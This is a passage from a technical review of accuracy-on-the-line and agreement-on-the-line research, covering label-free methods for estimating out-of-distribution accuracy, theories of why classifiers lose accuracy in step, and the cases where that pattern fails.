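4. Use this slope and intercept to convert a network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy, in the same way as with the accuracy line.

Suppose the shifted data are CIFAR-10.1 and a network has 95% ID accuracy, a probit of 1.645. The agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205, so the predicted OOD probit is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205, or about 1.205. That converts to an accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the accuracy line.

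ALine-S gives the same estimate for any two networks with the same ID accuracy, even if one of them disagrees with all the others on the new data. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement. If both lines have slope *a*, the gap between a pair's average accuracy and its agreement, in probits, should be *a* times as large on the shifted data as on the familiar data. So for each pair,

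average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + *a* × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement),

with every term in probits. Take two networks that each have 95% ID accuracy and agree on 94% of the familiar images. If they agree on 87% of the shifted ones, the formula gives an average OOD accuracy of 88.6%. If they agree on only 85%, it gives 86.7%. One pair yields only an average, but three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for the three separate accuracies. With more networks there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D looks for the accuracies that fit them best.

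The next table shows how far the estimates were from the true OOD accuracy, averaged over the networks, for some of the shifts. Thresholded confidence was the best of the rival methods on most shifts with a line. It sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of answers above it on familiar data equals the network's accuracy on that data, then uses the share above the same cut-off on the new data as the estimate. Raw agreement uses the OOD agreement itself as the estimate, as the equality of disagreement and error would suggest.

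| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Thresholded confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| Wildlife cameras (weak line) | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
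| Tumour slides (no line) | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

ALine-D's mean error ranged from 0.27 to 3.93 percentage points on the eight shifts with a linear trend, and was about 5 points on the two without one. Thresholded confidence did better on ImageNet-V2 but gave poor estimates for weaker networks, while ALine-D worked as well for weak networks as for strong ones.

Fewer than 15 networks were generally enough for ALine-D. With snapshots from a single training run, its mean error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

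Baek and colleagues stress that their method has a built-in check, because unlabelled data are enough to show whether the agreements lie on a line. This check is useful but incomplete. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreements lay on an almost perfect line, with an R² of 0.996, but it was several points away from the accuracy line, and the unlabelled data could not have revealed the gap.

Even small errors in these estimates matter for a safeguard. If it misses 4% of shifted inputs, an estimate that is off by two percentage points is off by half the safeguard's error rate.

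### Pretrained models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly for their own task. Classifiers fine-tuned from the same foundation model start out nearly identical, so they might keep giving the same answers on shifted data even where those answers are wrong. Agreement would then stay high while accuracy fell.

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues found that agreement between copies of a foundation model can follow the same line as accuracy, depending on how the copies differ. They used CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images, and trained only a new final layer for each copy. When the final layers started from different random values, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. When the copies differed only in the order of their training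 examples, or each saw a different random tenth of the data, agreement still followed a straight line, but one close to the diagonal, where copies agree as often on shifted data as on familiar data.

Anyone who applied ALine to those copies would see a good straight line but get accuracy estimates that were much too high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average error was about 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 36% with different subsets of the data and 37% with reordered data.

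A final layer trained on its own is a linear model, so this result also weakens the claim that only neural networks produce matching lines. The linear models that did not produce matching lines for Baek and colleagues took raw pixels as input, while these took features that a neural network had already learned. Whether the lines match may depend more on how much the models' mistakes vary than on the type of model.

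Combining several foundation models worked well for language. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 to answer questions about a passage of text. Although the models had been pretrained on different text, their accuracies fell on one line and their agreement on a matching line. ALine-D's estimates were within about 2% to 6% of the true scores on average. These models are now several generations old. The method was also unreliable for foundation models used without fine-tuning, which is how many people use language models today.

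### Adapting networks to the new data

Researchers can sometimes create a line where there was none by using test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A network rescales its internal signals using averages from its training data, and a simple form of adaptation recalculates those averages from the new data. TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts the network to make its answers more confident.

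Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, applied seven such methods to more than 30 network designs. On the tumour slides, TENT raised the R² of the accuracies from 0.33 to 0.97 and that of the agreements from 0.15 to 0.97. ALine-D's mean error fell from 13.5 points to 2.3. (The 13.5 is far above the 5.5 that Baek and colleagues measured on the same slides with other networks, which suggests that without a line the error depends heavily on which networks are in the collection.)

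Adaptation seems to work by making the shift simpler. Before adaptation, the networks' internal representation of each class in CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise pointed in a different direction from the one for the original images. After adaptation, the directions nearly matched and only the scale differed. Theory predicts an accuracy line under that condition.

Adapted networks can follow the line closely and still lose a lot of accuracy, as they did on one kind of ImageNet noise, where they scored about 40 points lower than on clean images. Adaptation also improved the fit to the line less consistently in networks without batch normalisation, the component that stores those averages. Because adaptation changes the classifier that developers tested, a safeguard's ID accuracy has to be measured again afterwards, as Kim and colleagues did.

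### A wider comparison

Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels have been shown to work on artificially corrupted images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such methods, including ALine, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measures the Spearman rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracies, and counts a method as effective if the correlation exceeds 0.7. This test is lenient because a method can rank the models perfectly and still overestimate every accuracy by ten percentage points.

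On the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, nine of the ten methods were effective. On re-created test sets and other changes in how people collected the images, usually fewer than half were effective, though nine worked, for example, on a set of photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. On three datasets that test a model only on the subgroup where it does worst, at most one method was effective.

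The agreement method was among the four best. Its correlation passed 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets and reached 0.996 on ImageNet-V2. On the tumour slides the correlation was −0.64, so the method tended to rank better networks below worse ones. Baek and colleagues' check should catch that case, since the slides show no agreement line.

It also scored −0.53 on chest X-rays of women who were ill. Because they were all ill, accuracy in this group is the share of cases that a classifier catches, and the agreement method tended to favour the classifiers that caught fewer. Yu and colleagues suspect that models fail on such subgroups because they have learned a misleading association and apply it with confidence. For example, networks trained on photographs in which most blond people are women tend to be confident that a blond man is not blond. Networks that share such an association will agree with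 one another while they are wrong.

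## Why do different models lose accuracy in step?

Nearest-neighbour classifiers and convolutional networks work very differently, yet both lie on the same line on CIFAR-10.1. There are two main explanations. Mania and Sra start from the observation that trained models mostly get the same images right. Miller and colleagues derive the line from the geometry of the data, and their argument works even for classifiers whose errors are unrelated. The difference matters for redundant safeguards because only Mania and Sra's explanation implies that the classifiers share most of their failures. Neither explanation covers agreement, which needs a separate theory.

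### Models that get the same images right

The similarity of two classifiers is the percentage of images that both get right or both get wrong. Two independent classifiers with 75% accuracy would have a similarity of 62.5% by chance, because both would be right on 56.25% of images and both wrong on 6.25%. In 2019, Mania, Miller and colleagues found that similarities on ImageNet were about 25 percentage points higher than expected for independent classifiers. An increase of that size would raise the pair's similarity to 87.5%, with both wrong on 18.75% of images, three times the rate for independent classifiers.

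Accurate models are almost always similar because they are all right on most images, which makes similarity hard to compare across pairs. Mania and Sra therefore use the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate of two models is right on an image where the more accurate one is wrong. For the pair above it is 6.25%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, and it shrank as the gap in accuracy widened. A better model therefore gets right nearly every image that a worse one does, as if each image had a fixed difficulty and each model could classify images up to a certain difficulty.

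Models are perfectly ordered if the dominance probability is zero for every pair. If three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, all three are right on 60% of images and all three are wrong on 20%. Only the middle and strong models are right on another 10%, and only the strong model is right on the remaining 10%. On a plot of shifted against familiar accuracy, these two groups of images account for the steps from one model to the next.

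A shift changes the size of each group. If both steps grow or shrink by the same factor, the three points stay on a straight line. If both steps start at 10%, and the lower one grows to 12% while the upper one shrinks to 8%, the middle model ends up 2 points above the line through the other two. That is the largest possible gap if the shift can't change either step by more than a fifth. Images that all three models get wrong can become more common without moving the points off a straight line, because they lower every model's accuracy equally.

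In general, let *a* and *b* be the two gaps in familiar accuracy, and suppose that the shift shrinks no step by more than a fraction δ₁ and enlarges none by more than δ₂. The middle model's distance from the line through the other two is then at most

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*),

plus a small allowance for groups that were almost empty to begin with. Mania and Sra use the same three accuracies to show that ordering and a moderate shift are both necessary for this guarantee.

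| Models | Shift | Accuracies before | Accuracies after | Middle model's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Unrestricted | 60%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 90%, 90% | 20 points |
| Independent errors | Moderate | 60%, 70%, 80% | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% | 16.3 points |
| Ordered | Moderate | 60%, 70%, 80% | Various | At most 5.5 points |

In the top row, the shift quadruples the lower step and leaves the upper one empty. In the next row, the models' errors overlap so little that a moderate shift can help one model and hurt another, and the middle model becomes less accurate than the weak one.

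"Moderate" here means no larger than the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. Mania and Sra measured that shift by examining, for every trio among the 66 models, the groups of images that some of the three got right and others got wrong. Apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point, no group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%.

Real models are only nearly ordered. For three models with these accuracies and dominance probabilities of up to 5%, Mania and Sra calculate that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three. In the ImageNet-V2 data, the largest deviation from the line on the probit scale was about one point. Similarity and a moderate shift therefore explain a rough line but not one this precise. Mania and Sra also doubt that the probit scale is special here. A fit made of two straight segments on ordinary axes matched the ImageNet models almost as well,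 with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998 for the probit fit.

The guarantee is much weaker for CIFAR-10.1, even though the models' accuracies lie just as close to a line. Some groups that made up less than 3% of CIFAR-10 more than doubled their share in CIFAR-10.1, and a bound that allows for such growth barely limits what the accuracies can be. This suggests that the guarantee would also be weak for safeguards, because two very accurate classifiers can differ on only small groups of inputs.

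If this explanation is right, redundant safeguards give less protection than their individual error rates suggest. Suppose the three ordered models served as redundant safeguards. The system would fail on the 20% of inputs that the strong model misses, because the other two miss those as well. If the models' errors were independent, it would fail on only 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%. Mania and Sra leave open why trained models are so similar. They suggest that the training data, the types of model or something else might be responsible.

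### A geometric model of the shift

Miller and colleagues consider a task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a point in *d*-dimensional space. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ in every direction, centred on μ for class +1 and on −μ for class −1. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. This multiplies the distance between the centres by α, then moves them by β in opposite directions along Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ.

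The classifiers in this model are linear. Each one multiplies every number in the input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive. Within a class, these totals follow a bell curve, and the classifier is right when the total falls on the correct side of zero. Its accuracy therefore depends only on how many standard deviations the middle of the curve is from zero. That number is the probit of the accuracy, which is why the probit scale suits this model.

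The shift multiplies the distance by α and the standard deviation by γ, so it multiplies every classifier's probit by α/γ, apart from the effect of the random push. Miller and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits that effect. For a classifier that does not depend on Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/*d*).

The slope α/γ measures how much of the contrast between the classes remains after the shift, relative to the noise. With the values in Miller and colleagues' simulation, α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should score 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% should score 94.8%. The slope would be the same if the centres stayed in place and the clouds widened by 43%, so we can't tell from the slope alone what has changed. In the simulation, linear classifiers followed the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour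 classifiers, which the theorem does not cover.

The number of dimensions matters only because of the random push, Δ. Without it, the line is exact in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, Δ could easily point along a classifier's weights and change its accuracy a lot. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. If β/γσ is 1, the theorem's limit at 95% confidence is 0.86 probits in 10 dimensions, 0.05 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.009 in the 100,000 dimensions of the simulation.

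This argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on the models. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that hurts some of them far more than others, so the relationship between the two accuracies may be far from linear. A safeguard against people trying to evade it may well face such shifts. A classifier can also depend on Δ because its pretraining data contained information about the shift, in which case it may lie above the line.

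Theorem 1 does not require the classifiers to resemble one another. In this model, two linear classifiers with perpendicular weights make independent errors, yet both lie on the line. If each is wrong on 15.9% of familiar inputs and the slope is 0.6, each is wrong on 27.4% of shifted inputs. The rate at which both fail together rises from 2.5% to 7.5%, which is still the product of their error rates. Accuracy on the line alone therefore doesn't show that classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs.

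For a line to appear, the clouds must keep their shape under the shift, though they need not be round. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature with class centres 0.1 from zero and a spread of 0.1, and another relies on a feature with centres 1 from zero and a spread of 1. Both have a probit of 1, so both are 84% accurate. If the shift adds independent noise with a spread of 0.5 to both features, the first classifier drops to 58% accuracy, but the second still scores 81%. ID accuracy then no longer predicts OOD accuracy. Real images behave in much the same way. Miller and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 results fit a line much more closely when the added noise had the same covariance, or shape, as the images.

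Theorem 1 covers linear classifiers with two classes, while the experiments mostly involve neural networks with ten or more classes. The theorem also predicts a line through the origin, but the fitted lines for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 have negative intercepts. The theorem might still describe the last layer of a network, which is a linear classifier that works on features computed by the earlier layers.

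Kim and colleagues tested this with their adapted networks on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. They compared clean and noisy features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. Adaptation raised it from 0.69 to 0.99 for the class centres and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the shape of the clouds. They then estimated α and γ from the features and predicted a slope of 0.751, close to the measured 0.758. The match was looser for networks saved at different stages of training, at 0.782 against 0.838.

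This is good evidence that the geometry matters in real networks, though the slope test covers only one kind of noise. The theorem also assumes that all the classifiers use the same features, but each network learns its own.

The line may be a special case of a monotonic curve, which always runs in one direction but need not be straight. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) studies linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty's strength or the amount of training data varies, the ID and OOD error rates trace such a curve. For some shifts, the curve becomes a straight line when plotted on a stretched scale similar to the probit. Different model families can follow different curves.

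LeJeune and colleagues find that the straight line relating performance on familiar and shifted data has a different cause when models predict numbers instead of classes. The line then depends on whether the familiar and shifted data vary along the same directions. In one object detector, 100 of the 512 directions accounted for about 96% of the variation in its features on both the familiar and the shifted photographs, and the two sets of directions largely overlapped. The lines for naming objects and for locating them may therefore have separate causes.

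### Theories of agreement

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies random-features models, two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. Each model outputs a number, and the disagreement between two models is the average squared difference between their outputs. The inputs come from a normal distribution whose covariance changes at test time. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, features and training examples all become very large.

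Whether disagreement follows a line depends on what the two models share:

- If they have different random first layers, disagreement on shifted data is an exact linear function of disagreement on familiar data, whether or not they share training data. This requires more features than training examples and no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the line is only approximate.
- If they share the first layer and differ only in their training data, disagreement does not follow a line.

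Where the agreement line exists, it has the same slope as the accuracy line, but its intercept can differ. This fits the random-feature models that Baek, Jiang and colleagues tested in 2022. On some shifts, those models' agreement line had nearly the same slope as their accuracy line but did not coincide with it. This does not explain why both slope and intercept match for deep networks.

The theory also implies that the disagreement between two models trained on the same data shrinks to zero as their first layers become extremely wide. In that limit, the training data alone determine the models' answers, and their different random starting points no longer matter. The models can still make errors, but they would make the same ones, so using both as redundant safeguards would be no better than using one.

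Lee and colleagues checked the theory on two-class versions of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, corrupted ImageNet images and the tumour slides. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but prediction error did not clearly follow one, particularly on the ImageNet images and the slides. They attribute this to a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, which doesn't affect disagreement because disagreement is measured without labels. In such a case, anyone who checked for a line using unlabelled data would find one and wrongly conclude that accuracy was predictable.

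*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) returns to classifiers and to Miller and colleagues' normal clouds. It begins with shifts that only rescale the clouds' centres or spread. Under these shifts, every linear classifier lies exactly on the accuracy line. Agreement between two classifiers then depends on their accuracies and on a similarity score, which is the cosine between their weights after adjusting for the shape of the clouds. The shift multiplies the probit of each accuracy by the slope of the line but leaves the similarity score unchanged.

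The next table shows this calculation for two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy and a slope of 0.6, using the formula for agreement in this model.

| Similarity score | ID agreement | OOD agreement if it followed the accuracy line | Actual OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 64.5% | 60.2% |
| 0.3 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 75.8% | 83.0% |

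In this example, a pair follows the accuracy line only if its score is near 0.3, meaning its errors are somewhat correlated. Pairs that are too similar agree too often after the shift, as did the copies of CLIP that differed only in the order or selection of their training examples. A pair with a score of 0 has independent errors and falls below the line. At a score of 0.3, both classifiers are wrong on 4.5% of familiar inputs and 11.1% of shifted inputs, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% if their errors were independent.

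Trained classifiers often have suitable scores even though nobody aims for them. Baek and colleagues represent a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random starting direction. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so a mixture's score depends almost entirely on how much of the best classifier it contains. Classifiers the researchers trained by gradient descent had scores similar to those of the mixtures. The theory predicts matching lines when the best classifier is very accurate on familiar data, the shift is not too severe, and the data vary in many directions. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, the scores scatter widely and the agreement line becomes less clear.

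To test the last condition, Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP features and applied 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images. Agreement was noticeably less linear than accuracy for six of the corruptions.

| Corruption | R² of accuracy | R² of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
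| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |

As predicted, the features varied in fewer directions on the six corruptions with weaker agreement lines. The theory therefore applies reasonably well to final layers trained from random starting points on one fixed set of features. It doesn't cover whole networks of different designs, in which Baek, Jiang and colleagues first observed the pattern.

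This explanation also seems to conflict with Mania and Sra's, because it requires that models not be too similar, while theirs requires that they be very similar. The conflict is less serious for mild shifts, such as ImageNet-V2 (accuracy slope 0.946), because a wide range of similarity scores then gives a good agreement line.

Baek and colleagues also argue that agreement should not give false reassurance, because a classifier that deviates from the accuracy line also disturbs the agreement line. If the best classifier has 99% ID accuracy, the deviating one has 90% and the slope is 0.8, their bound implies that the disturbance is at least 88% of the original deviation. But the bound covers only one of the three components of the deviation in agreement, and the other two might partly cancel it. The set-up also excludes shifts that change the labels but not the inputs, such as a hospital adopting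 a new definition of pneumonia. After such a shift, accuracy could fall by any amount without changing agreement.

### Fog, noise and newer theories

None of these theories can predict from a description of a shift whether a line will appear. Miller and colleagues highlight the contrast between fog and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Noise is far easier to describe mathematically, and the way it changes the covariance helps explain why the line breaks down. But fog also does more than rescale an image's pixel values, and it still produces an almost perfect line. They also found that every corruption gave a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they couldn't explain why.

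Whether models lose accuracy in step may depend as much on their features as on the corruption. Gaussian noise breaks the accuracy line for networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, but under the same noise, linear classifiers on CLIP features still follow a line with an R² of 0.93. If features matter this much, knowing that the corruption is fog or noise isn't enough to tell whether there will be a line. Researchers can examine how the models represent the images once they have shifted data, but that does little to help them predict the effect of a shift nobody has seen yet.

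What the models have learned can also break the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) analyses linear classifiers when the shift affects only nuisance features, which have no bearing on the true label. Such a shift does not break the line by itself, but it does if the classifier has put weight on the nuisance features, the shift pushes against those weights, and many inputs lie close to the boundary between the classes. Miller and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by assuming the shift's direction is random.

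*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) offers a theory that replaces ID accuracy with a different predictor. It concerns linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal signals. To predict how well a probe will rank positive cases above negative ones on new data, the theory uses the probe's similarity, adjusted for covariance, to a probe suited to that data. The relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98. As in the older theories, the line depends on using the right geometry. R² fell to 0.83 when the adjustment used the wrong covariance, and to 0.79 with a cruder but common type of probe.

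Models may be similar because they share design features. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports an experiment in which several networks learned a function that depends only on distance from a central point. The networks all used ReLU units, a standard component that makes a network's output change in straight-line pieces. Because of this shared design, their outputs all continued in a straight line in the same direction at distances beyond those in the training data, so the networks agreed closely while being badly wrong. This was a toy problem in predicting numbers, and it can't explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which contain no ReLU units, lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks.

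## When does the pattern break down?

The pattern breaks down in two ways. Under some shifts, two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracies. Under others, most models stay on a line but one group, usually models pretrained on other data, falls off it. The first is the more serious problem for a designer, because ID accuracy is then a poor guide to OOD accuracy. In the second case, the designer may only need to fit a separate line for that group.

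### Tumour slides and artificial noise

The Camelyon17 tumour slides are the clearest case of scatter. Miller and colleagues trained a range of neural networks and random-feature models on them, from different random starting points. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. The ID test therefore could not distinguish a model that had kept its accuracy from one that did no better than guessing.

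The spread remained after the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so luck in training doesn't explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it considerably but did not remove it.

Repetition in the test data may be part of the cause. Patches from one slide or one hospital look alike, so thousands of them may carry no more information than far fewer unrelated images. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few photographs. Repetition in the test set made OOD accuracy vary far more than repetition in the training set did. If a hospital tested a classifier on 10,000 patches from only ten patients, and the classifier mishandled the staining on one patient's slide, it could get about 1,000 patches wrong at once.

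Miller and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by adding artificial noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, the straight-line fit had an R² of only 0.44. When noise of similar strength had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93 for the same models. Isotropic noise probably does the most harm to models that rely on features with little variation.

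In the theoretical version of this shift, a penalty on large weights makes linear classifiers more robust. The penalty favours features that vary a lot, which need only small weights and are less affected by the noise. The training method therefore affects OOD accuracy in a way that ID accuracy does not reflect.

Even the way researchers divide a dataset can affect the pattern. Miller and colleagues found a less regular trend on a version of the wildlife task that splits the familiar photographs differently into training and test sets.

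### Surveys of many shifts

Miller and colleagues found only a few exceptions, but they examined a limited number of shifts. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) examined many more in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. From 36 image datasets covering ten tasks, they formed 172 pairs of one familiar and one shifted dataset. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. Some networks were trained on the whole familiar dataset and others on only 100 or 10 images per class.

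A clear line appeared on only some of the pairs. The plots fell into four typical patterns.

| Pattern | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Varies | Rises with ID accuracy |
| Vertical line | Nearly the same for every model, and usually close to 100% | Varies widely |
| Horizontal line | Varies | Very low for every model |
| Cloud | Varies | Hardly related to ID accuracy |

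Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks was largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. If the vertical line meant only that the familiar test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the good networks should have ranked highest on every shifted dataset.

Despite these exceptions, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measurement they made on familiar data, including calibration and resistance to deliberate tampering. They never found a trend in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and they recommend maximising ID accuracy as the best way to raise OOD accuracy. Accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted OOD accuracy even better. The hospital buying a classifier may therefore learn more from a test on X-rays from a third hospital than from any test at the hospital that built the classifier. Testing on artificially corrupted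 versions of the familiar images is a weaker substitute, because accuracy on corrupted images behaved much like ordinary ID accuracy.

The survey covers only images and only networks pretrained on ImageNet, so it doesn't show how often the linear trend fails to hold for text or tables of patient records.

### When better models do worse

In principle, the line can slope downward. Suppose that the boars in the familiar photographs usually stand in mud and the foxes in snow, but the reverse is true at a new site. The more a classifier relies on the background, the better it does on the familiar photographs and the worse it does at the new site. A cue like this, which helps on the training data but has no stable connection with the answer, is called a spurious feature.

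In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report that falling lines also occur in practice. They began with ten networks that had already learned the tumour task and differed only in their random starting point. They retrained only the final layer of each, from ten new starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed, although the differences in ID accuracy were small.

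To get a wider range of classifiers, they also trained final layers in groups of 24 with a penalty on similarity. For each pair of layers, the penalty measures how far the same small changes to the features would alter both layers' answers, which pushes the layers to rely on different features. With these classifiers, the falling trend became obvious and appeared alongside a rising one. This suggests that OOD accuracy improves with ID accuracy up to a point, then declines as the classifier adapts too closely to the familiar hospitals.

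Wenzel and colleagues included the tumour slides in their survey but did not find that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models. When they plotted only the classifiers with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had also picked their training settings in advance to include the best-performing models, which may have left out classifiers that gave up some ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy. But they also trained many weaker networks on a few images per class, so a narrow range of ID accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

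The effect also appears without the special training method. Teney and colleagues tried standard methods on five more datasets and found falling trends, of varying strength, on four. Two of the clearest were on a set of research papers, where the shift comes from the passage of time, and on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. On both, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different points in training, so a developer who stopped at peak ID accuracy would have missed the model with the highest OOD accuracy.

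Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often this happens. On the tumour task, methods that build in extra knowledge about the slides have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments, so the pattern is not inevitable there.

They suggest that the patterns depend on the size of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones give scatter or a falling line, and extreme ones leave every model with low accuracy. This ordering is informal, and size alone is a poor guide, since the adapted networks that Kim, Sun and colleagues tested in 2023 lost about 40 points of accuracy on one kind of ImageNet noise and still followed a line. Models need not follow a line when an adversary who knows them chooses the shift.

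Wrong labels in the training data can also produce a falling line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* describes an experiment in which more than 400 networks were trained on the satellite images, using a training set where geographic region was a misleading cue to land use. Some networks were trained on correct labels and others on labels that each had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The results depended heavily on whether the networks memorised the wrong labels.

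| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rising |
| Corrupted | Yes | Falling |
| Corrupted | No | Rising, but weaker |

Networks in the last row had their training stopped early, had fewer internal units or had stronger penalties on large weights. An experiment with coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the misleading cue, gave a similar result, with a rising trend when few labels were wrong and a falling trend when many were. In these experiments, neither misleading cues nor wrong labels reversed the trend on their own.

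To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the true answer, and the effects of these nuisance features can add up under distribution shift. Suppose a linear classifier gets an input right by a margin of 10, and under the shift each nuisance feature it uses changes that margin by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 such features, the margin falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the classifier gets the input wrong about 6% of the time. With 40, the margin falls by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, and the error rate rises to about 94%. The extra 30 features may do little harm on familiar data, where nothing shifts them in a consistent direction.

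In simulations with linear classifiers, a larger training set always raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when some of the labels were wrong, because the classifiers had more wrong labels to memorise. The 50% corruption rate in the satellite result is far higher than a careful developer would accept, so the result shows that the reversal can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

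### Misleading cues and the choice of benchmark

If spurious features can reverse the trend, something must explain why so many studies find a rising line. Networks may rarely rely on such features, or relying on them may not lower accuracy on the shifted test sets, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with a 2019 study of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting the tube, and it would be least reliable for undiagnosed patients.

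One hypothetical classifier looks only at the lungs and catches 80% of cases everywhere. Another also looks for a tube, and catches every case with a tube but only 60% of cases without one.

| Hospital | Patients with a tube | Lung classifier catches | Tube classifier catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Second hospital | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Emergency department | 10% | 80% | 64% |

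At the second hospital, the classifier that relies on the tube is still the better one, and a researcher who tested many such classifiers there would see a rising trend. Tubes are less common there than at the training hospital, but the shift is too small to make the cue harmful. The weakness shows up only where fewer than half the patients have a tube.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also examined OOD datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They consider these datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features, and suggest looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relationship between a spurious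 feature and the correct answer. Stanford HAI reports that they also found spurious correlations in a text dataset of two million public comments from news sites.

This argument limits what a rising line can prove, but models that did better on the older satellite images still did better on the later ones. A hospital that expects a similar shift can reasonably use that result, though not to rule out harm from a cue that stayed reliable throughout the test.

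Stanford HAI reports that the researchers recommend choosing benchmarks because they lack a line. But a line may be missing for other reasons, such as noise with the wrong covariance or a test set full of near-identical images, so its absence doesn't prove that the benchmark tests for spurious features.

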